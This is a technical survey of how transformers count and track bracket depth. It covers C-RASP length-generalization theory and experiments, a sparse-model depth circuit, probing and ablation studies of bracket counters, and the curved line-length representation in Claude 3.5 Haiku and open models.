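Their learner is given the right answer for every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks the simplest transformer, or very nearly the simplest, that has room for n tokens and reproduces these answers without error. The measure of simplicity combines the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and how strongly position codes alone draw attention between distant tokens. The learner repeats this for each larger n. If the task has a program, every transformer it picks beyond some value of n is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens, twice the training length.

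If a program exists for the task, a solution of fixed complexity works at every length, so the learner never has to pick anything much more complex. Only finitely many different algorithms fall below that level of complexity. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some finite length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs are that long.

Programs may also use positions, but only by following a repeating pattern, such as odd and even, or by looking back a fixed distance. The guarantee does not cover tasks that need more than this.

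Actual training uses gradient descent on a sample of strings and doesn't explicitly search for the simplest model. The theorem also doesn't give the length at which the guarantee begins. It is better read as a reason to expect that the tasks C-RASP programs can solve are the ones on which transformers generalize to longer inputs. Experiments can test this prediction.

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) prove in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that bounded-depth Dyck has a program even with several bracket types. The program can count openers and closers separately for each type and level. Openers and closers alternate within a level, so the two counts for every type must match after each closer. In `([)]`, the second and third tokens are both at level 2. After the third, the program has counted a round closer at that level but no round opener, so it rejects the string. With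 twenty types and a maximum depth of ten, the program needs 200 pairs of counts.

With unlimited depth, this method would need an unlimited number of counts, and no other program avoids this. Huang and colleagues show that in the transformers covered by their guarantee, the first half of an input can pass only a number of bits proportional to log n to the second half, about as much as a fixed number of counts can hold. A stack with two bracket types needs a bit for every open bracket, so Dyck-2 has no program.

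No such program exists for PARITY either. A program can test whether one count exceeds another, but it cannot take a remainder, which PARITY requires because its answer changes with every additional 1. Position codes help only in special cases. For example, a repeating code that marks every second position lets a program tell whether a string made entirely of a's has even length.

The flip-flop language is a simple model of a memory cell. In its strings, a and b write to the cell and e leaves it alone. A string belongs to the language if the last write was b. The strings `abe` and `bae` contain the same symbols but leave different values in the cell. Counts nested inside counts can distinguish these two, but Huang and colleagues prove that no single program works for every sequence of writes. Finding the top of a stack is difficult for the same reason, because it requires finding the most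 recent opener at some depth. Bounded-depth Dyck avoids this difficulty because a closer cancels each opener before the next one arrives at that level, so a count can replace the search.

### How well the predictions hold

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 150. They found programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages that Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal had assembled, and proved that the other four had none. The models generalized to longer strings on the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four, which included flip-flop.

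In a broader comparison, Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do. They trained models of three sizes, with nine kinds of positional encoding, on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on inputs up to size 256. They counted a task as solved if any one model scored above 90 percent at every input size. C-RASP correctly predicted 13 of 16 outcomes, more than any other theory, but two of its three misses were on bounded-depth brackets.

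| Language | C-RASP program? | Did any model extend from 32 to 256? |
|---|---|---|
| Dyck-1 | yes | yes |
| Dyck-1, bounded depth | yes | no |
| Dyck-2, bounded depth | yes | no |
| Dyck-2 | no | no |
| PARITY | no | no |

The models learned both bounded-depth tasks when training and test strings had the same length, so they failed only when the test strings were longer. On PARITY, the transformers could not even fit their training data. This failure points to an optimization problem and does not confirm C-RASP's explanation.

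The third miss was a task in which the model has to find an earlier copy of the current token and output the token that followed it. The task has no C-RASP program, yet small transformers learned it and generalized to longer inputs. C-RASP can only average equally over positions, whereas a real attention head can weight positions by their content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that, for a family of lookup tasks with m-bit keys, the size of any C-RASP program grows roughly as 2^m, while a single softmax head can do the task with width proportional to m. A head that attends to an opening bracket at a matching depth also selects by content, so C-RASP leaves out an operation that matters for brackets.

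In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) have since worked out exactly which regular languages have a C-RASP program. These are the languages that can be recognized by a chain of bounded-depth Dyck checkers, which track nesting up to a fixed depth. Each checker reads the input together with the states of earlier checkers.

Their test starts with a table of every distinct effect a string can have on the state of the machine that recognizes the language. It then factors out integer counters one at a time until nothing is left or no further counter helps. The language has a program if and only if nothing is left. The test runs in time polynomial in the size of the table.

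The test separates languages that look almost alike. `(ab+bbaa)*` contains strings made of the blocks `ab` and `bbaa`, and `(ab+aabb)*` contains strings made of `ab` and `aabb`. In the first language, the number of a's minus the number of b's rises above zero during `ab` and falls below zero during `bbaa`, so its sign identifies the block. In the second language, the difference rises above zero during both blocks. The illegal string `abaababb` then makes the same steps between values of the difference as the legal string `aabbaabb`, but in a different order. Only the first language has a program, and transformers generalize to longer inputs much better on it than on the second.

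Yang, Veseli and colleagues trained models on 125 regular languages with strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them at lengths up to 500. The models had no positional encoding and had to report the machine's state after every symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on languages with a program and fell sharply soon after the training length on the others. For each language, the researchers picked the model settings that did best on the longest strings. They then tried up to 1,000 random initializations, stopping once five runs were perfect at the training lengths, and reported the best of those runs. The results therefore show that training can find a solution that works on longer strings, but they don't show that it usually does. The failures are stronger evidence because they occurred even with this selection.

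These results look better for C-RASP than the bounded-depth failures that Altabaa and colleagues report. The two groups used different training lengths, output formats and positional encodings. The encoding can make a large difference, as Yao and colleagues also found for bounded nesting. C-RASP does not predict which encoding will work for a given task.

### How long the training strings must be

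A guarantee that holds only above some unknown training length is of limited practical use. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) gives a sufficient training length that can be calculated in advance from a limit on the program's complexity, for one-layer C-RASP programs and a restricted kind of two-layer program.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no such calculation exists for C-RASP in general, even at depth 2. They turn each equation with whole-number unknowns into a program that accepts some string only if the equation has a solution. No algorithm can decide whether such equations have solutions, so none can decide whether two programs accept the same strings. If we could calculate a limit on the length of the shortest string on which two programs disagree, we could decide whether they accept the same strings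 by checking every string up to that limit. The required training length therefore grows faster than any computable function of program size.

This is a worst case over all programs up to a given size, but an ordinary task such as Dyck-1 may need only short strings. The worst case holds even for a learner that sees every string up to the training length and fits them all perfectly, so practical training cannot avoid it.

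Fixing the precision inside attention as well as outside it restores the bound on training length. The strings needed are at most exponentially long in the size of the program, and some programs do need strings that long. But these transformers recognize only regular languages, so they can't recognize Dyck-1 with unbounded depth. No class of transformers seems to allow both exact, unbounded counting and a computable training length for every program.

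### Counting beyond linear comparisons

Counting in C-RASP is linear. A program can test whether a text has more a's than b's, or more than twice as many, but it cannot multiply two counts. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers without positional encodings can evaluate any combination of polynomial inequalities in the token counts.

A transformer can multiply two counts by averaging twice. In a ten-token text with three a's and four b's, a first layer can give every position the share of a's, 0.3. The feed-forward layer keeps this number at the b's and replaces it with 0 elsewhere. A second average then gives 4 × 0.3 / 10 = 0.12, the product of the two counts divided by 100. This requires every position to attend to the whole text, as in the transformers that Sälzer and colleagues study.

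Their experiments suggest that transformers can learn such properties too. For instance, they efficiently learned to test whether the square of the number of a's is at least the number of b's. C-RASP therefore misses some of the counting that transformers can learn, just as it misses lookups by content. But these properties ignore token order, so they don't help with matching bracket types.

### Writing out intermediate steps

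Everything so far concerns a transformer that answers in one pass. If it can write intermediate tokens first, it can simulate a Turing machine, as Merrill and Sabharwal's construction shows. But it must then learn steps that keep working as the written text gets longer. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) shows that this requirement removes much of the advantage of writing intermediate tokens.

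One result covers models with a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings. If every step such a model writes follows a C-RASP program, the model can decide only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits whose gates can take majority votes. Transformers that answer directly have the same limit. Dyck-k is in TC⁰, so this limit does not rule out recognizing balanced brackets.

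Writing steps can still help with tasks inside the class if the format suits the model. For PARITY, Kraus and colleagues have the model alternate between writing "even" and "odd" until it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. For an input with three 1s, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd", and the last word is the answer. Each step only requires comparing two counts and looking at the previous word. Models trained on inputs up to length 30 remained accurate to length 60 with this format but not with a more obvious one.

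Two additions extend the guarantee beyond TC⁰ to anything that a Turing machine can compute. First, the vocabulary grows with the input, and each position gets its own label, which the model can copy when it needs to refer back. Second, the model logs each change to a memory cell as an old value and a new one. Suppose a cell changes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and then to 1 again. The log holds two changes into 1 and one change out of it, so the current value must be 1. This turns the flip-flop problem of finding the latest write into a comparison of counts. In experiments on tracking permutations of five objects, labels alone kept models accurate up to 1.7 times the training length, and adding the log improved this further.

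### Many codes for one function

None of these theorems determines how a trained network stores depth or a stack. They concern the strings a network accepts or the tokens it predicts, and very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. For Dyck-(k, D), a network could keep a count for each type and level, cancel matched pairs layer by layer, or look up the last opener at the current depth. Even a network that runs the seven-line program for Dyck-1 could hold the numbers of openers and closers in two separate directions, hold only their difference, or place that difference on a curve.

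## The view that a count is a magnitude along one direction

A transformer can store a count as a magnitude using a simple mechanism. If an attention head with equal weights uses a value vector **v** for opening brackets and −**v** for closing ones, its outputs for all strings lie on one line through the origin. A later layer can read the result with a single dot product and compare it with a threshold. Attention always averages, so training only has to find suitable value vectors.

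Researchers have found this kind of averaging in ordinary trained models. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) uses features that grow with the number of times something has appeared in the text to describe attention heads in GPT-2 small, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Some of these features appear in the first layer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, translated small trained transformers into short programs. They counted a program as faithful if its predictions matched the model's on at least 90 percent of inputs. Their program for brackets nested up to four deep starts by averaging equally over the tokens.

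The translation replaces each layer normalization with a linear map, which usually made little difference in models that generalize to longer inputs. Layer normalization can bend a straight line of averaged counts into an arc. Since a linear map keeps the line straight, any such bend seems to matter little in these models. A single dimension may still lack the resolution for long counts, which is part of Gurnee and colleagues' explanation for the curve they found.

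### A depth circuit in a sparse model

The most detailed example of a direction code for nesting depth comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025). They trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each part of such a network connects to only a few others, so a person can trace a computation by hand. Most of the models had eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, where a channel is one coordinate of the residual stream vector.

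For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. A circuit is a set of nodes, such as single neurons or channels that a layer reads or writes. They froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation on the training text. In the bracket task, the model sees an unfinished Python list and must choose between `]`, which closes a flat list such as `[5, 3`, and the single token `]]`, which closes a nested list such as `[[5, 3`.

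The circuit for this task has 7 nodes and 4 connections. It starts with the embedding of `[`, which writes to three residual channels. In layer 2, a value channel of head 125 adds these three channels, so it is active at every opening bracket. The head's queries are close to zero and its keys are constant, so it attends equally to all tokens and averages this signal over the text so far. It writes the average to residual channel 1249, whose magnitude encodes the depth.

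The model then has to turn this size into a choice between two tokens. Head 80 in layer 4 does this by using channel 1249 as its query. The head has an attention sink, which here is a learned constant in the denominator of the softmax that absorbs attention but contributes no value. If the query-key score is x at each of n tokens and the sink's score is s, the tokens together receive a share of attention equal to

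$$\frac{n e^{x}}{n e^{x} + e^{s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s - x - \ln n}}.$$

Suppose there are 20 tokens, the sink's score is 12, and x is 6 in a flat list and 12 in a nested one. The tokens then receive 5 percent of the attention in the flat list and 95 percent in the nested one, so doubling the channel's value acts almost like a switch. When the tokens get the attention, head 80 writes to residual channel 1079, which makes the model predict `]]`.

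This mechanism should fail in two situations. Averaging over more tokens makes the signal smaller, so a long nested list should look flat. An unmatched `[` earlier in the file makes the signal larger, so a flat list after it should look nested. The table uses invented token counts and a threshold of 0.15 to illustrate both errors.

| Text | Tokens | `[` tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Correct choice |
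|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 10 | 1 | 0.10 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 10 | 2 | 0.20 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Longer nested list | 20 | 2 | 0.10 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment containing `[` | 12 | 2 | 0.17 | `]]` | `]` |

Gao and colleagues found both errors. Long nested lists made the full model, not just the extracted circuit, choose `]`, and this error tracked the activation of channel 1249. A code comment with an unmatched bracket made the model choose `]]` for a flat list. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability, which were trained without the limit on nonzero weights.

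The hand-built networks that match brackets by depth avoid dilution by also computing 1/i and using it to cancel the effect of position. This circuit has no such correction and, as described, detects only opening brackets, so it subtracts nothing for closing ones. Channel 1249 therefore measures how common `[` has been in the text, which is a good guide to depth only in short and simple lists.

### How much the sparse circuit establishes

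The seven-node circuit omits a contribution from attention in layer 3, which also writes to channel 1249, apparently to amplify the signal from layer 2. Gao and colleagues removed this contribution from the circuit and scaled up layer 2's output to compensate. To check that the contribution was redundant, they replaced it in the full model with a linear function of layer 2's output. The model's average prediction loss on Python code rose by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, which suggests that it is mostly but not entirely redundant.

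The search for small circuits can also find one that the full model doesn't use. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the method on three English-language tasks, mostly setting removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages. The search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes, more than 95 percent accurate, for a nonsense task in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. In another case, a head attended strongly to a name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended equally to every token because the search had deleted its queries and keys.

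The depth circuit depends on a head that attends equally to tokens, so Drori's objection applies to it. But the long-list experiment used the full model, which failed as expected if it computes depth by averaging. The depth circuit is therefore more credible than one supported only by pruning.

The sparse training itself favours a code that uses a single channel. Each neuron can read from or write to only a few channels, which, as Gao and colleagues note, makes the model less likely to spread a concept over several of them. A dense model has no such constraint, so it could store depth along a slanted direction that involves hundreds of channels, or along a curve. The researchers used learned maps to connect sparse models to a dense one, and they changed the dense model's predictions by editing a single channel of a sparse model. They did this for the type of quotation mark and for whether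 a line begins with a word such as `while`, but not for nesting depth. The dense models' errors on long lists suggest that they average too, but they could also have learned to predict `]` after a long list without averaging, if most long lists in the training code were flat.

The task also compares only two depths, and any two points lie on a straight line, so greater depths would be a harder test. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), seven pretrained dense models were at least 99 percent accurate when the next token had to contain one or two closing parentheses. The four GPT-2 models were never right when it had to contain four. A network can therefore separate flat from nested text without a counter that works at greater depths.

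### Probing for several counters

In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained transformers on pure bracket strings from Dyck-1 and from Shuffle-k with two, four and six bracket types, then trained a separate linear probe for each bracket type's depth. They describe the results as stack representations, although counters are enough for these languages.

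Selectivity is a probe's accuracy minus that of a control probe trained on scrambled labels. It was 48.8 percentage points for Dyck-1, 68.7 for the first counter of Shuffle-2, 83.6 for the first counter of Shuffle-4 and 85.8 for the second counter of Shuffle-6. The Dyck-1 score may be lower because the control probe was more accurate there, rather than because depth is harder to read. If the control probe is right 51.2 percent of the time, a perfect probe would have a selectivity of only 48.8 points.

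These scores are good evidence that depth is linearly readable, but they don't establish that it is a magnitude along one direction. The probes are classifiers with a separate output for each depth, and such a classifier can be perfect whether the counts lie on a line or an arc. For a count x on a line, the output for depth c can be 2cx − c², which is largest when c equals x. For counts on an arc, the output for c can be the dot product with the point for c, which is also largest for the right depth. Depth may even be readable from an untrained network, since attention with random weights also averages its inputs. Tiwari and colleagues don't claim that the models use what the probes find.

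### Removing the depth direction

Singh tested whether transformers rely on such a direction by removing it. His one-layer models had four attention heads and a width of 64, and they predicted the legal brackets perfectly on held-out strings of up to 50 tokens. He trained a depth probe for one bracket type and took the direction to which its outputs were most sensitive, the top right singular vector **w** of the probe's weight matrix. He then removed a share α of the component along **w** from each final state **h**, with α ranging from 0 (no change) to 1 (complete removal). He repeated this for each counter in Shuffle-k with two, four, six and eight bracket types. The share of strings predicted entirely correctly fell to nearly zero, while the share of correctly predicted positions fell less. Removing random directions had no effect. Singh concludes that the stack representation is causally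 necessary and that no other encoding compensates for its loss.

The design of the model makes much of this result unsurprising. The decoder, which turns the final state into predictions, is a single linear layer. Since a closing bracket in Shuffle-k is legal only while its own count is above zero, the decoder can be right at every position only if, for each type i, there is a direction $\mathbf{u}_i$ and a constant $b_i$ such that

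$$\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_i > 0 \quad \text{exactly when} \quad d_i > 0.$$

Any accurate model with this decoder has such directions in its final state, regardless of how its earlier parts compute the answer. Depth is closely related to whether depth is above zero, so the main direction of a depth probe is likely to overlap with one of these directions.

The fall to nearly zero is also less drastic than it sounds, because losing a single yes-or-no answer can cause an error in almost every string, even if the other counters are intact. Suppose the removal affects only one bracket type, and the decoder now always treats its closing bracket as illegal. Every string that contains this type has at least one position where the closing bracket is legal, so the decoder makes an error on every such string. If the decoder instead always treats the bracket as legal, it makes an error at the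 end of the string, where every count is back to zero.

Random directions are a weak comparison, because in 64 dimensions a random direction has on average only 1/64 of its squared length along any given direction. Removing one therefore barely affects the information the decoder uses. A stronger control would remove directions that account for as much of the activations' variation as **w** but that a depth probe doesn't use.

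The experiment also doesn't rule out other encodings. If the final state held a second copy of the depth in directions that the decoder doesn't read, that copy would not affect the decoder's output, because the decoder's weights are fixed and nothing else runs after the removal.

Partial removal could help show whether the magnitude matters. Suppose depths 0, 1, 2 and 3 have those same values along **w**, and the decoder's threshold is 0.5. Removing 80% of the component (α = 0.8) reduces the values to 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the decoder misses depths 1 and 2 but still gets depth 3 right. If the feed-forward layer has already reduced depth to a yes-or-no signal, all depths above zero should fail at the same α. Singh's accuracy figures combine all depths, so they can't distinguish these two cases.

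A better test would intervene between attention and the feed-forward layer, then rerun the rest of the network. If adding a fixed amount of a direction there made the model behave as though one more bracket were open, the direction would be part of the computation, not only its result. Singh names interventions inside the network as the next step. Results from one model may not carry over to others, since removing depth information changed little in the bracket models of Sharma and colleagues.

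### One direction for each counter

Shuffle-k needs k counters, and a linear decoder needs at least k dimensions to use them. With six bracket types, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations of zero and nonzero counts, and the decoder has to separate them with six flat boundaries. Six flat boundaries can divide a five-dimensional space into at most 63 regions. The final state therefore needs at least six dimensions, even if it holds only whether each count is zero and not the depths.

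Using k directions is still a direction code if each counter has its own fixed vector and the state is their sum,

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{h}_0 + d_1\mathbf{v}_1 + \dots + d_k\mathbf{v}_k.$$

If the count for each bracket type is a magnitude along one direction, opening a bracket of type i moves the state by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the other counts are. High probe accuracy for each counter doesn't establish that the steps are constant in this way. A test would have to check whether the step from depth 1 to depth 2 for round brackets stays constant when the number of open square brackets changes.

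The vectors don't have to be perpendicular, but ablations are harder to interpret if they aren't. Suppose round brackets use **v**₁ = (1, 0) and square brackets use **v**₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Two open round brackets and one open square bracket give the state (2.6, 0.8). The dot product with (1, −0.75) recovers the 2, and the dot product with (0, 1.25) recovers the 1. Removing the direction that reads the square brackets leaves (2.6, 0), which changes the round count from 2 to 2.6. Removing **v**₂ itself would have left the round count at 2. An ablation based on a probe removes a reading direction, so it can disturb other counters. Accuracy for each type of closing bracket would show whether this happened in Singh's models.

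## The view that a count is a position on a curve

The bracket circuits described so far separate only a few depths. Counting the characters in a line of text requires a much larger range, since a line can run to 150 characters or more. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count as a position on a curve when it breaks lines.

Suppose a text is wrapped at 50 characters and the current line reads `element with atomic number 13, also called`, which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and the next word, "aluminum", would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the next word were "tin", the line would reach only 46 characters and the word would fit. The model reads tokens, so it doesn't see the line width or the character count directly. It has to infer the width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current one, and compare the remaining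 space with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

The researchers removed all line breaks from a varied collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters in steps of 5, always breaking between words. By the third line of a text, Haiku predicted the breaks with high probability at every width.

### A curve through six dimensions

For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the early-layer activations of all tokens at that count. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much variance each captures. The first six directions captured 95 percent of the variance among the 150 averages. The averages form a helix-like shape in the first three directions and a more complicated twist in the next three.

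As with the half-circle of thirteen points, the linear probe's R² of 0.985 is compatible with a curve. The count is also noisier than that figure suggests, since a classifier with one output per count was typically off by five characters on individual tokens.

The researchers found the curve using a sparse dictionary of 10 million features, trained with a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The activity of ten features varies smoothly with the count. Each is active over a limited range, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. Usually two neighbouring features are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. A reconstruction from these ten features alone follows the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

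Two interventions tested whether the model uses this subspace. In the first, the researchers removed the leading components of the averages from one early layer. Prediction loss rose by a large amount only where the next token was a line break. In the second, they changed the apparent count at the end of the aluminum prompt by replacing each activation **a** with

$$\mathbf{a} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{42} + \boldsymbol{\mu}_{c},$$

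where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_c$ is the average activation at count c. They did this in three neighbouring early layers for the last two tokens, keeping the count on the earlier token six characters lower. Making the replacement only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

These results are good evidence that the model uses the subspace, but they don't show that the curve's bend matters. All the replacement points lie on the curve, and a later layer that read a single direction within the subspace would respond to them too. Better evidence for the bend comes from the attention heads that build and compare the counts.

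### Adding up straight pieces

Attention changes the count representation about four times as much as the feed-forward layers do, so Gurnee and colleagues focused on attention heads. In the first layer, the outputs of each important head lie close to a straight line, and the curve appears only when the heads' outputs are added together.

In a simple example, three heads each write to a separate dimension. The first head's output rises from 0 to 1 over the first 50 characters and then stays at 1. The second head's output does the same between 50 and 100 characters, and the third's between 100 and 150. The sum of the outputs moves in a straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0), turns at 50 characters towards (1, 1, 0), and turns again at 100 characters towards (1, 1, 1).

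Haiku's heads cover different ranges because they shift their attention away from the previous line break at different points. In a simplified version with one head, all the attention starts on the line break, and each later token takes a fixed share α. The break contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes in proportion to its length. The output is therefore proportional to the number of characters since the break, but only for the first 1/α tokens, after which the break has no attention left to lose. With α = 0.05, one head covers only 20 tokens, so longer lines need more heads that start later.

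The real heads are cruder. One of them attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, which pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. It then spreads its attention over recent tokens, and once the break receives none, the estimate defaults to about 40 characters, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each. Short tokens lower this estimate and long ones raise it.

Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads also take the first layer's estimate as input, so their outputs are already curved, and they sharpen the overall curve.

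The researchers used this account of the heads to predict when the model would make errors. Some of the counting heads also attend to the string `@@`, which marks the start of a block in listings of code changes. When the researchers inserted `@@` into the aluminum prompt, these heads split their attention between it and the line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. They also tried 180 two-character insertions, most of which lowered the probability of a new line only moderately from its original 0.79. The most disruptive insertions were mostly code symbols or delimiters, and many of these also drew attention away from the line break.

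### Matching the count to the line width

The token for each line break holds a second count, the length of the line it ended. The possible lengths form another curve. The model has to compare a point on one curve with a point on the other to detect whether the current line is nearly full.

Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the character count with the line width. The query comes from the current token and carries the count, and the key comes from the previous line break and carries the width. The curves for count and width are poorly aligned in the residual stream, where the cosine similarity of matching points reaches only about 0.25. The head's query and key matrices raise it to close to 1. They align each count best with a width a few characters larger, so the head attends most strongly to the line break when the end of the line is near.

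A plain circle can illustrate the operation. Let each character turn a vector by 2 degrees, for both the count c and the width w, and let the head turn the count a further 10 degrees. The attention score is then

$$\cos\big(2^\circ \times (w - c - 5)\big).$$

It is highest when five characters remain, whether the line is 50 or 100 characters wide. One fixed rotation therefore works for every width.

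Haiku has several boundary heads with different offsets, usually in groups of about three. One head alone would not distinguish all the distances. In the group the researchers analysed, the first head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that separates all the distances. Those two dimensions capture 92 percent of the variance among the averages for each amount of remaining space. Removing them mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and replacing the average for one distance with the average for another changed the model's prediction.

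### Deciding whether the next word fits

About 90 percent of the way through its layers, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If each were a single number, the state for "aluminum" would be (8, 9), with eight characters left and nine needed, and the state for "tin" would be (8, 4). The model should break the line whenever the second number exceeds the first, so one straight boundary separates the states that need a break from those that don't.

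Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a boundary, a plane in three dimensions, to averages of real activations. On individual tokens it separated line breaks from other positions with an AUC of 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen line-break position scored higher than a randomly chosen other position 91 percent of the time. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

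In this comparison, the two quantities range only from 1 to 15, and their curves bend only moderately. The final decision is therefore close to comparing two magnitudes, each represented along its own direction. The same model represents a long count on a strongly bent curve and a short count on a nearly straight one.

### The case against a single direction

Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the extra dimensions. The first is that attention can't easily match two counts that each lie along one direction. The attention score is a dot product, so it is proportional to the product of the two counts. A count of 45 on a line 50 characters wide gives 2,250. The same count on a line 100 characters wide gives 4,500, although that line is less than half full. The model therefore can't use a fixed threshold on the product to detect that a line is about to end. With more dimensions, a rotation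 makes the score depend on the difference between the counts.

This applies only to comparisons made inside an attention score. A head could instead copy the line width to the current token, and a feed-forward layer could subtract the count and test the difference, which would require only one direction. The rotation in Haiku therefore shows a use for the curve, but it doesn't prove that line breaking requires one.

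The second reason is that a curve can separate neighbouring counts better than a straight line can. If the counts are equally spaced along a ray, the vector for count 150 has to be 150 times as long as the vector for count 1. Spacing the counts widely enough to survive noise therefore requires very long vectors. Normalization makes this worse, because it turns a straight line into an arc of at most half a turn, like the arc in the layer-norm hash. A curve that winds through six dimensions can be much longer than that arc while its vectors stay similar in length.

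Haiku's other counts fit the second argument. The curve for characters in the line covers 150 values and needs six dimensions, while the curve for remaining space covers fewer than 40 values and needs two. However, if a classifier's typical error is five characters, the early layers don't clearly separate neighbouring counts, and they resolve closer to 30 positions than 150.

All these measurements end at 150 characters, so they don't show how the curve in Haiku continues beyond that length. The curve can encode only a finite range of counts, because vectors of limited length in a fixed number of dimensions can represent only a limited number of points that remain distinguishable despite noise.

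### Where the ripples come from

In Haiku, the vectors for neighbouring counts are similar. Their cosine similarity becomes negative for more distant counts, then positive again for counts still further apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing. It corresponds to ripples in the curve, which they explain as the best way to pack many distinguishable points into a few dimensions.

Suppose each count should be similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to all the others. With 150 counts, this ideal is easy to achieve in 150 dimensions. The best approximation in fewer dimensions, measured by squared error, keeps only the largest components of the ideal similarity pattern. If the points are arranged in a circle, these components are sine and cosine waves. Five dimensions have room for a constant and two pairs of waves. If all five have equal weight, two points that are an angle δ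 apart have similarity

$$\frac{1 + 2\cos\delta + 2\cos 2\delta}{5}.$$

| Angle apart | 0° | 36° | 72° | 108° | 144° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 1 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.20 |

The ideal pattern would stay at zero after the first fall. The truncated version overshoots zero and comes back, as the similarities in Haiku do. The researchers also simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point was attracted to its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled by the rest, and the resulting curve rippled too.

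Packing does not fully explain the shape. Boundary heads use a linear map to slide the count along its curve. This is possible with Haiku's curve and the wave-based curve, but generally not with the curves in the simulation. Waves describe Haiku's curve well, capturing at most 10 percent less of its variance than the same number of principal components. The need to compare counts may therefore have shaped the curve as much as the shortage of dimensions did.

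Another theory explains the ripples without assuming a shortage of dimensions. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) study word embeddings, which are vectors learned from how often words occur near each other. They prove that each principal component of the embeddings is a wave if how often two years appear together, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart they are. Slow waves have the largest amplitudes and give the overall arc or loop, and faster waves add the ripples. They found the predicted shapes for months and historical years in both word embeddings and large language models.

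This theory doesn't directly cover line breaking, because a character count is not a word and attention heads have to compute it afresh on every line. But both explanations rest on the same mathematics. Whenever the similarity of two values depends only on the difference between them, the principal components are waves or close to waves.

The theory also explains why linear probes do so well on curved codes. A probe can approximate a straight ramp by adding up waves. On a closed circle, the slowest sine wave accounts for 61 percent of the variance in position, and the three slowest together account for 83 percent. An open curve is easier to read because its two ends don't have to meet.

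A helix in a PCA plot is weak evidence on its own, because waves arise so easily. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) warns of "phantom oscillations", wave patterns that PCA can produce from smoothly changing data that doesn't oscillate. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) notes that a random walk gives similar curves, and recommends checking their turning points against independent evidence.

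The share of variance in the leading components can mislead in the same way. If each additional character moved the activation one step in a completely new direction, the 150 averages would fill 149 dimensions, yet the first six principal components would still capture about 91 percent of their variance, and the first three about 83 percent. Haiku's 95 percent in six dimensions is only a little higher. The interventions and the rotation by boundary heads are much better evidence for the curve.

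### The same curve in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the curve in models with public weights. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters, measured how often each model predicted the line breaks, and trained linear probes for the count at every layer. The table gives GPT-2 and Gemma-3 accuracies as ranges across several model sizes.

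| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 63.9–75.1% | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% | 0.363 | 78.8% |

In most of these models, three dimensions capture well over the 83 percent of the count's variance expected from random steps, but in GPT-2 they do not. GPT-2 is also the weakest at breaking lines. The largest GPT-2 model did far worse than the smaller Pythia-410m, so size does not explain this weakness. T-Tech suggests that the training text matters more.

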